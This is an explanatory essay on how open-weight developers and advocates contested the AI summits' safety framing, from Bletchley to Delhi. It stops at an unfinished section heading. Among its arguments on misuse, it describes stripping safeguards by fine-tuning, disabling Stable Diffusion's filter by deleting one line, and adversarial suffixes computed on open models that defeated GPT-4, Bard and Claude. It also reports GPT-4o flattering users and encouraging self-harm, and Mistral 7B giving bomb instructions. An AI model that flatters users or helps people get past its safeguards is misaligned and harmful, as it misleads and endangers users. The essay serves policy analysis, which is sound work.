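# How open-weight developers and open-source advocates contested the AI summits' safety framing

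## Open-weight models and the AI summits

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. The British hosts focused their meeting on the safety of the most capable models. One concern there was that some developers post the weights of powerful models online for anyone to download. Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and other defenders of this practice replied that openness makes AI safer and that closed control concentrates power. The dispute continued through the later summits.

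### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data. What the trained model can do depends on them. Muse Spark Open, a coding model whose weights Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights and uses about 42 billion at a time. Anyone who has the files can run the model with freely available software. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the whole model fits across two Apple desktop computers, so running it does not require a data centre.

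Most people use closed models, whose developers keep the weights on servers they control and process users' requests there. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, that distinguish downloadable models: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw access, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use. All five arise because users can run the model without the developer. Advocates of release emphasise access and adaptation, while critics emphasise that developers cannot withdraw access or monitor use.

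That independence has practical uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which continues a scientific review that governments agreed to support at Bletchley, notes that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on additional data, for example to work in a minority language or to draft legal documents. Some research on how models arrive at their answers requires the weights, which a paid service does not supply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Outside researchers could then do safety work on a model close to the best of its day. To repeat the training, however, researchers also need the data and the training code, which most developers do not release.

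Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or put protections around it, such as filters on requests and answers, checks on who the customers are, and bans for abusive accounts. The surrounding protections stop working once the weights are released, because a user can run the model without them. Trained refusals remain in the downloaded model, but fine-tuning can remove them, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. In their view, enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which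 ordinary, harmless data had this effect.

Users also get past closed models' refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to evade them. But the developer of a closed model can look for such attempts, add a filter and cut off the account. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because other people would run it without Meta's surrounding protections, and it recommends in the documentation that anyone who builds a product on the model add their own protections.

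A developer cannot fully undo the release of an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the closed models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Four months later the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues contrast the two cases because OpenAI could not have reversed the second release. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies on private machines remain. A corrected version also reaches only the users who choose to install it.

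Tse and colleagues write that a developer can open any closed model later but can never close an open one. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced their framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, so critics of open release are not the only ones making this point. The asymmetry does not show that any particular model is dangerous enough for it to matter, since a harmless model is still harmless if nobody can recall it.

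### Degrees of release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, outside programmers can send it requests from their own software, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. At the fourth, customers can fine-tune the model, but it stays on the company's servers, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. At the sixth, the data and code are available too, but the licence restricts some uses, as with BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience. At the seventh, the weights, data and code are all public and the licence restricts nothing.

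The loss of control described above happens at the point on this scale where the weights become downloadable. Until then, the developer can still monitor and intervene. Releases further along the scale add to what outsiders can study or lawfully do.

Licences for open-weight models vary widely. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits almost any use. The licence for Muse Spark Open is far more restrictive. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists these terms: a product that uses the model must display the words "Built with Muse", a company that earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta, and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant breaches.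 A licence gives the developer grounds to sue but no way to see what a user is doing or switch off a copy, so it matters far more for commerce than for safety.

Licence terms are also one reason people dispute the label "open source". In ordinary software, the phrase means that anyone may use, study, change and share the program. Meta long described its Llama models as open source, although their licence imposes restrictions and Meta withheld the training code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition for software, rejects that description. The Initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty* (2025) reports that its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, said on a panel at a Paris trade fair that an open-source AI system must come with its weights, training code and, where possible, data. Meta's representative on the panel replied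 that the definition was still under debate. The term "open-weight" avoids this dispute because it describes only what people can download.

### The four summits

The summits' central term was "frontier AI", which their texts use to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The threshold therefore rises as models improve, and whether open-weight models meet it depends on how far they trail closed ones. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year. By October, according to Lambert, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and the best American one, Muse Spark Open, still trailed several of them.

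| Summit | Host | Title | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration; agreement on government-led testing of new models before release; support for an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by 16 companies and later by four more |
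| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Declaration with China's signature but without those of the United States and the United Kingdom; launch of Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, and of ROOST, which offers open-source safety tools |
| Delhi, February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration, a set of voluntary principles under seven headings |

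According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the British government deliberately limited the first summit to the safety of frontier models because other international forums already dealt with AI more broadly. By the Delhi summit, the subject had widened to economic growth and sharing AI's benefits, and more governments were involved. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations behind the declaration as the summit ended, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

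Openness seems to have become more central to the summits' programme between Bletchley and Paris, though some accounts exaggerate the change. Delegates at Bletchley did discuss openness, but mostly as a problem for safety policy to handle. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists a debate about open-source models among the matters for future sessions. Its *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of notes on the opening day's eight roundtables, refers to open models or open release in four of them. These records do not fit a literal reading of a story repeated in *AI Action Summit* (2025) by OpenUK, a British group that campaigns for open technology. According to that story, speakers at Bletchley said "open source" only twice, whereas the term came up in every discussion in Paris.

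### The parties

Five organisations recur on the side of open release:

- Meta, the American owner of Facebook, published the weights of its Llama models and was the largest company to defend the practice.
- Mistral is a French developer whose commitment to open weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes it, also serves France's aim of sovereignty in AI.
- Hugging Face runs a website where developers post models for others to download.
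- Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, hosted a joint statement in favour of openness on the eve of the Bletchley summit.
- The Open Source Initiative defends the stricter meaning of "open source", which puts it at odds with Meta as often as with the closed developers.

Three companies stand for the closed approach:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and sells access to its strongest models through its own service.
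- Anthropic makes the Claude models and keeps their weights private.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the closed Gemini models.

These camps were never uniform. Members of both spoke at a Princeton–Stanford workshop shortly before Bletchley, and Klyman's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* records a fair amount of common ground. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face held that responsible development requires openness, but Joelle Pineau of Meta said that her company began every project intending to open all its parts and sometimes decided against it. William Isaac of Google DeepMind warned that releasing highly capable systems has drawbacks, and granted that closed release does too, since the wider community learns less from it. Meta was also among the seven companies that published safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic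 and Google DeepMind. Casper's co-authors include a researcher at Hugging Face, several at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the report commissioned at Bletchley.

Companies' positions also changed, so where a company stood in 2023 is a poor guide to where it stood three years later. OpenAI released no language model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. Earlier in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. Meta moved partly the other way. Muse Spark, launched in 2026, was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In August Meta announced a return to open weights, and in October it released Muse Spark Open but kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta opens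 a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of both safety and capabilities.

The wording of the summits' agendas and the companies' pledges is public, so anyone can compare one summit's texts with the next to see what changed during the dispute over openness and what stayed the same. It is harder to establish whether the dispute caused the changes. Advocates of openness lobbied between Bletchley and Paris, but in the same period the chair passed from Britain to other governments with their own aims, and DeepSeek released R1 three weeks before the Paris summit opened. Any of these could explain more favorable wording about open models.

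## The case against open release at Bletchley, and the reply

On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley summit, delegates split into eight roundtables. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired Roundtable 2, on unpredictable advances in AI capability, whose agenda included open-source development. According to the UK government's summary, the participants agreed that open models increase transparency and help research. They also concluded that a dangerous open model is "impossible to withdraw" after release, which made them particularly concerned about misuse. They asked for an open discussion to balance the risks and benefits.

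Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, led the scientists in Roundtable 8. They wanted people to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and said the answer depends partly on a model's size. They called for off switches that nobody can remove, which are hard to imagine in a model whose weights anyone can edit. But they also warned against the kind of concentrated power that the internet had produced, a worry that defenders of open release shared. Roundtable 6 had national approaches to open-source models on its agenda, but its published summary contains no conclusion about them.

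The summaries list points without naming speakers, so they do not show how opinion divided. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told Politico, in a newsletter that OpenUK (2023) reproduced, that there was "no real consensus" at the roundtables she attended. She compared the arguments for open source to saying that anyone can have a gun, and then said that a ban would give all the power to the big companies. Michael Frank of CSIS described a general scepticism about open models, aimed almost entirely at Llama 2, which Meta had released in July. The two accounts are compatible, because delegates could agree that nobody can recall a released model and still disagree about what to do.

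A week before the summit, the UK government issued background papers for the delegates. The main one, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper, not a statement of policy. *Frontier AI* compares open release with access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It warns that open release is permanent, that safety features are easy to remove, and that private use would probably go undetected. But it also calls open release essential for innovation and for wider research into AI safety.

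They also do not treat the API as a secure alternative. It lets a developer monitor use and reverse a release, but outsiders can still extract some of a model's abilities. For example, researchers had trained the open model Alpaca on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca lacked GPT-3.5's safety features. An API may also make misuse easier, since it requires less skill and equipment than running a model oneself. A companion paper on company safety practices leaned further towards closed release. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, it said that an API gives a developer significantly more ways to address misuse.

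The hosts at Bletchley recorded open release as a safety concern, but Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, spoke against limiting it. He told Politico that he saw start-ups reach billion-dollar valuations within months "off the back of open source", and that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way".

### The argument for withholding weights

The fullest early version of the case against open release came out in September 2023. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, considered models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. By "open-sourcing" they meant making at least the weights and the model's architecture public, so their argument covers open-weight models whatever the licence. It rests on four premises:

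1. Release is irreversible.
2. Users can remove a released model's safeguards.
3. Developers cannot monitor what users do with it.
4. Capabilities will grow until some models can help to cause extreme harm, such as mass physical injury or the disruption of key services.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denied that model weights cannot be recalled once they are released. Seger and colleagues add that releasing a corrected version does not solve the problem. People update ordinary software because the new version works better for them, but a safety update to a model often makes it do less, so anyone who wants the blocked function has a reason to keep the old version.

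They note that users could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning a model to restore a dangerous ability takes more work, but someone with the equivalent of a graduate course in machine learning could do it. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The same method also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

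Developers can monitor even fine-tuning through an API by inspecting the customer's training data. They lose that check once the weights are public, and a malicious user does not need a large budget. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. Some attacks might need only a few answers from the model, for instance to find one critical flaw in a power grid's software.

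The argument depended most on its premise about growing capabilities, which had the least evidence. The paper conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. It relied on the trend in capabilities and on a report from Anthropic, whose biosecurity testers judged that Claude's contribution to biological misuse was "likely small today" but could become serious within two to three years.

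Even if all four premises hold, they do not settle whether open release does more harm than good, because release helps defenders too. Seger and colleagues therefore use a framework from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to assess whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how many extra people would work on defences, whether good fixes exist and how easily those fixes spread. For ordinary software, openness usually favours defenders, because attackers tend to find the flaws anyway, a patch normally fixes them completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Seger and colleagues expect the reverse for AI models, because developers often cannot locate the source of a fault, their fixes are partial, and people who hold copies need not install them.

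They call this conclusion tentative and expect the balance to vary from model to model, so their recommendation is conditional. They think some future models will be too risky to release, "at least initially", but could become safe to release later as society's defences improve. They do not say how capable a model must be before this applies, and they admit that the line is hard to see in advance. But they also think it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks, and this assumption gives defenders of open release the most to object to.

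Much of the paper concerns how to obtain the benefits of openness by other means:

| Benefit of open release | What Seger and colleagues propose instead | Difficulties they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can evaluate models | Gradual release through an API; independent auditors; "red teams" that attack a model to find its failures; bounties for reporting them | Developers may choose friendly auditors; testers without full access may miss problems |
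| More people can build applications and do safety research | APIs that give researchers deeper access; downloads for vetted groups | Weights may leak; developers may favour groups that serve their interests |
| Control over AI spreads beyond a few companies | Public deliberation on major decisions; democratically chosen boards; regulation | Companies may capture the regulators |

Alternatives to open release have substantial difficulties. OpenAI's early bounty trial for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, but they seemed to reveal little that the company's own testers had missed. Meta vetted researchers case by case before giving them the weights of its first LLaMA model, but the weights leaked online within about a week. Such a leak turns restricted access into irreversible release, without the public benefits a developer might have planned for. Later proposals have kept the basic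 approach. *Beyond the Binary*, for example, recommends tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety.

### The joint statement

The best-known reply to the summit's framing was a short open letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They answered that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power and hurt competition.

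The letter calls for investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", with three aims. The first is to speed up understanding of what AI can do and what harm it causes, through independent research and shared knowledge. The second is to help regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems, so that the public can hold developers to account. The third is to make it easier for new companies that want to build responsible AI to enter the field.

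Mozilla lists 1,821 signatures. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta signed, as did Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face. People with little stake in those companies' success also signed, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. So did Anne Bouverot, who later prepared the Paris summit for France.

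Some signatories were part of the process they were criticising. Marietje Schaake chaired one of the Bletchley roundtables, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was on the panel that reviewed the UK discussion paper. Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI had commented on Seger and colleagues' draft.

The signatories were a broad coalition and could agree only on a general text. They say openly that they differ on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, and they don't assert that every model's weights should be public. The letter mainly disputes the claim that proprietary control is the *only* way to prevent large-scale harm. Seger and colleagues took a different position. They objected to releasing some future models and wanted outsiders to have other kinds of access, so a person could sign the letter and accept their paper's conclusion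 without contradiction. The letter also appeals to history without naming a case, so its arguments need support from elsewhere, much of which Delangue, Mensch, LeCun and others supplied in their own statements.

### Whether outside scrutiny makes models safer

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made the argument from scrutiny to a US House committee in June 2023. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023) cites University of Maryland research on watermarking, which marks a model's text so that software can later recognise it as machine-made. The researchers had used OPT, a language model that Meta had released openly, so openness had helped outsiders develop a safeguard that closed developers could also use.

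Delangue also cited a Stanford study that scored developers on their compliance with the EU's AI Act. BigScience, a project associated with Hugging Face, was the only one to score above 75 per cent, while several companies, including Anthropic, scored below 25. This is weaker evidence, because compliance with a law that rewards disclosure is a poor measure of how much harm malicious users could do with a model.

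Mensch made a similar case in a 2024 conversation with the investor Elad Gil, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. He recalled that Mistral "had to speak up" the previous October in response to what he saw as a big movement against open-source AI. He said openness was the right way at that point to make the technology secure and well evaluated.

Seger and colleagues agree that more people examining a model will find more problems. But they argue that finding a flaw does little to fix it, and that outside researchers can often do their work without developers releasing the weights to everyone. Many evaluations only require sending prompts and reading the answers. Research into a model's internal workings is an exception, but in 2023 its methods were too immature for the largest models. Many academics also lacked the computing power to run such models, even if they could download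 them.

That answer depends on developers granting the access, and the paper gives some evidence that they might not grant enough. One group of researchers wanted to compare two families of OpenAI models to see what a particular training method had changed, but gave up because they could not tell whether the method was the only difference. The paper also warns of "independence by permissions", in which academics do good work but only on questions the company's access rules allow. Researchers with an open-weight model don't need the company's permission, at least where the weights alone are enough for their question.

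Outside researchers used the open weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to develop a method for defeating safeguards, and their work supports both positions. It revealed a weakness in GPT-4, Bard and Claude that the companies could then study, but anyone else with the same weights could use the discovery to attack those models. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly developers can repair such weaknesses, and the comparison with ordinary software is not reassuring on this point.

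### Misuse of closed models, and who answers for it

Defenders of open release also argued that keeping the weights private does not prevent misuse. Hugging Face said in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in September 2023 that nobody outside can help reduce the risks of a fully closed model. People can use a hosted model to generate disinformation, it added, though the developer learns from users' feedback. A fully open model supports broader research "but risks misuse". The company concluded that developers should research safeguards alongside models, whichever kind of release they choose.

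Critics of open release argued that it made misuse easier, not that closed models were safe. Seger and colleagues state that open-sourcing is not to blame for malicious use, but argue that it spreads dangerous abilities further and removes obstacles. Examples of people misusing ChatGPT therefore do not refute them. Such examples would count against them if a closed service's filters and account bans stopped so little misuse that releasing the weights made no practical difference. Neither side had measured this in 2023.

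Mistral went further than Hugging Face. That autumn it released its first model, Mistral 7B, without any moderation. The model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Llama, ChatGPT and Bard refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said on stage, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He argued that a model was a tool, "almost as a programming language", and that the company building an application on it should decide what it would answer. He accepted that Mistral should give those companies the means to restrict the model.

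He extended the comparison to law in November 2023, when the EU was considering rules for general-purpose models. He argued that governments ban malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate the programming language C, which people can use to write malware (quoted in Willison, 2023). In an interview the next month, he called the technology "neutral" and saw no point in regulating a mathematical tool (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024, *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)*).

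This division of responsibility is reasonable when a bank or a hospital builds a product on a model. The bank has customers, regulators and a reputation to lose. But critics feared a user who would download the weights and question the model directly, with no application maker in between. The analogy with C is also imperfect, because a programmer has to know how to write malware before C is any help, whereas the worry about capable models was that they would supply the missing expertise. Participants in Bletchley's Roundtable 1 judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people.

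During the summit, the journalist Casey Newton offered a simpler analogy in Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. If someone had just invented the hammer, opponents of regulation would sell it freely, outlaw assault and pay for a police force. This would more or less work, since most people do not hit each other with hammers. But it would work partly because one person with a hammer can do only limited damage before the police arrive. The analogy may fit models used for ordinary fraud or spam, but not those used to make a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic. It therefore assumes an answer to how dangerous models will become.

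The three companies best known for defending openness differed on safeguards. Meta published weights but trained Llama to refuse some requests. Mistral left decisions about refusals to its customers. Hugging Face favoured what Delangue called "ethical openness", which includes documentation, community moderation and, for sensitive models, limits on who may download them. These limits resemble the access for vetted groups that Seger and colleagues recommended.

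### Concentrated power

Defenders of open release also argued that if only a few companies may hold powerful models, those companies decide what everyone else can do with AI. This argument did not depend on how much misuse open release caused. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it his main concern. In The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he warned that regulating open-source AI would leave a handful of companies from the United States and China in control of AI platforms, and wrote that this threat to democracy and cultural diversity kept him up at night.

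Others shared this worry for different reasons. Delangue told Congress that a few well-funded organisations dominated the field and gave outsiders little access, even to systems that drew on open research. Mensch wanted AI to be less centralised and more competitive. According to Innovators Under 35's *Arthur Mensch* (2024), European leaders embraced Mistral as an alternative to the American companies. In 2026 Mensch told business customers that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over those who depend on them. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* noted that this advice suited Mistral, since it pointed customers to the company's own products.

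The UK government's discussion paper, part of the summit's background reading, also treats a closed market as a source of risk. It describes how training costs and an early lead can entrench a few large developers, and mentions reduced choice, surveillance and the erosion of democratic norms among the possible results.

The best answer from Seger and colleagues is that publishing weights spreads some kinds of control and leaves others where they were. They separate four things that people mean by "democratising" AI:

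- *Development.* Open weights help most here, because outsiders can study and modify a model they could never have afforded to train.
- *Use.* People can adapt a model to local needs, although most still need someone to build them a simple interface.
- *Profits.* Users can earn money with a model without paying its developer, and rival products put pressure on large companies.
- *Governance.* Publishing weights does least here, since the public gains almost no say in how companies develop AI or how governments regulate it.

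Training the most advanced models cost between $10 million and $100 million at the time, and the authors expected the figure to reach billions. Outsiders could modify a model that a large company released but could not easily build the next one themselves. The original developer might also gain influence, because it could absorb outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already knew its tools. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Android is for phones. When Meta releases a model, one company also makes a decision that affects everyone.

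These limits weaken the argument but do not defeat it. A hospital that holds a copy of a model keeps it if the developer raises prices, changes its terms or goes bankrupt, even if the developer remains far ahead in research. But the argument cannot show that release is safe. It identifies a political risk to weigh against the risk of misuse, and somebody still has to judge how serious each is. Wendy Hall described that choice fairly well in her two remarks at the summit, about guns and about big companies.

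In a post on 29 October 2023, three days before the summit, LeCun named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying", according to Futurism. He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves and shut out competitors. The computer scientist Andrew Ng likewise suspected that large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open models. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger (Hogg, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, 2023). The worry about capture had support beyond Meta, and in February 2024 a House of Lords committee called the risk "real and growing" (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). But Meta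 had commercial interests too, and a company can gain from a rule that is nevertheless justified. The accusation is a reason to examine proposed rules closely and to ask who could afford to comply with them, but it does not address the four premises.

### Capabilities that did not yet exist

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, attacked the premise about dangerous capabilities. Speaking in London just before the summit, he compared fears about AI to earlier "moral panic" over video games, radio and the bicycle. He said critics were holding a "Dutch auction", meaning that they were trying to outdo one another with outlandish predictions. He recalled forecasts that self-driving vehicles would have put truck drivers out of work by then, but the United States was short of drivers. Hogg notes that in July Clegg had called language models "quite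 stupid" and said they were far short of being able to act autonomously.

LeCun made a more technical argument in an interview before the summit, which The Decoder summarises in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "preposterous". He argued that current models did not understand the world and could not plan or truly reason, and that human-like AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs. He also said a machine could be cleverer than people without wanting to rule them.

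Failed forecasts about trucks show that people can exaggerate what a technology will do by a given date, but they are weak evidence about a different technology, and the example of the bicycle is weaker still. Clegg and LeCun's view of the AI models of 2023, however, was close to the official one. Participants in Bletchley's Roundtable 3 concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out from future systems. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) reported that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely, and noted that many of those predicting human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it.

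The other side replied that the decision about release has to come before there is evidence of harm. A government can wait for accidents before tightening the rules for most products, because manufacturers can recall them. If the first serious incident revealed a danger in an open-weight model, its developer could no longer withdraw the weights. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted developers to test models before release, including versions that testers had deliberately fine-tuned for misuse.

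LeCun's own forecast lends some support to this reply. He told his interviewer that there was "no question" that machines would surpass human intelligence in most areas, and he welcomed the prospect. He was confident about that future because he believed engineers would design controllable systems with suitable goals and limits. But with open weights, whoever holds the weights may be able to change the goals and remove the limits. His claim that the models of 2023 were weak could not resolve this problem, and later models have long since overtaken them.

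Much of the misuse that worried Seger and colleagues also didn't require a superhuman machine. An assistant that helps an incompetent attacker through a few difficult steps could be dangerous even if it is, in Clegg's phrase, quite stupid in other respects. Clegg and LeCun responded to the most dramatic claims, those about extinction, and left the narrower concern about biological and cyber attacks mostly unanswered.

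### Present models and future ones

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the problem was. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he placed Meta at the optimistic end, with LeCun making its scientific case and Clegg its political one. He placed people who feared human extinction at the other end and put himself in the middle, among those who saw a series of separate and manageable dangers.

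Part of this disagreement over open release arose because people had different models in mind. Clegg and LeCun were mostly defending Llama 2 and its contemporaries. Seger and colleagues were writing about models they expected soon, and agreed that open-source development had done more good than harm so far. Both could be right, since it might have been sensible to publish Llama 2 but reckless to publish some successor to it.

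Irreversibility does not close that gap, because it applies to each model separately. Publishing Llama 2 did not oblige Meta to publish the next version, and by 2026 the company was withholding its most powerful model. Those at Bletchley who were sceptical of Llama 2 therefore needed another reason. There is one in the UK government's discussion paper, which states that people can cheaply improve an existing model with better prompts, additional software tools and fine-tuning, so a model that seems harmless at release may become more capable later. How much more capable was uncertain, and it is hard to believe that such additions would have turned Llama 2 into a weapon of mass destruction.

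The good record of existing open models gave defenders of openness a strong argument against restricting those models, but a much weaker one against any future limit. The joint statement refers to "current and future harms", but all its evidence comes from the past. To apply that evidence to future models, its signatories would have needed to show that scrutiny and defence improve at least as fast as the ability to do harm.

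The summit's vocabulary made the confusion worse, because the "frontier" moves as models improve. The UK government's annex forecast that open-source models would almost certainly improve but remain behind the frontier. If so, rules for frontier models would cover few open ones. But the level of skill a model needs to help someone make a pathogen does not rise each time a company launches a better model. An open model could reach that level a year after the closed ones and, by then, not count as frontier. Seger and colleagues wrote about "highly capable" models for this reason.

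At the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit, Peter Cihon of the software platform GitHub proposed making the dispute more concrete by asking two questions about any feared misuse: how much AI added to the existing problem, and then what marginal risk came from making a model openly available. He thought governments should regulate high-risk uses, whether the model was open or closed. Answering his questions required measurements, and few existed at the time. According to the annex, experts had no agreed measures of dangerous capabilities. Researchers at the RAND Corporation were still conducting a study comparing what language models could contribute to a biological attack with what an attacker could already find online.

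## What tests show about the risk that open weights add

In February 2024 Peter Cihon and 24 co-authors published a method for answering the questions he had asked at the AI Fringe. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), defines marginal risk as how much open-weight models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. Several co-authors, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, worked for organisations that favoured openness. But the method counted against release in one of the two cases the paper works through.

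### The marginal-risk framework

The framework adapts threat modelling, a routine exercise in computer security, and has six steps:

1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and how they would go about it.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Fraudsters sent deceptive emails long before they had language models, for example.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws.
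4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* The analyst asks what an open model lets attackers do that they could not do before, and whether existing defences would stop it.
5. *Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.* Defenders may adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* One such assumption might be that defenders will keep pace as models improve.

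The fourth step allows different baselines. An analyst can compare an open model with the world as it stands or with the same model released as a paid service. In the second case, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the service is safe, so the analyst has to check how well its filters work in practice.

They applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools on their own systems, and the authors knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long faked such images with Photoshop, but open image models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person on a laptop or phone. Such pictures had already harmed people, and the authors saw few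 plausible defences.

Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. One of the six, Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyber attacks, lacked evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete analysis may still reach the right conclusion. The grades therefore showed that researchers had measured little by early 2024, but not that the risk was small.

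Open-weight advocates could cite two new trials on biological risk, including the RAND study that was under way during the Bletchley summit. Neither found that language models gave people significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Both trials are now dated because they involved models that are several generations old.

The framework has acknowledged limits. It doesn't weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits or against the cost of withholding it, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The analyst also chooses the baseline, and that choice can determine the result.

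### Why the baseline matters: an invented example

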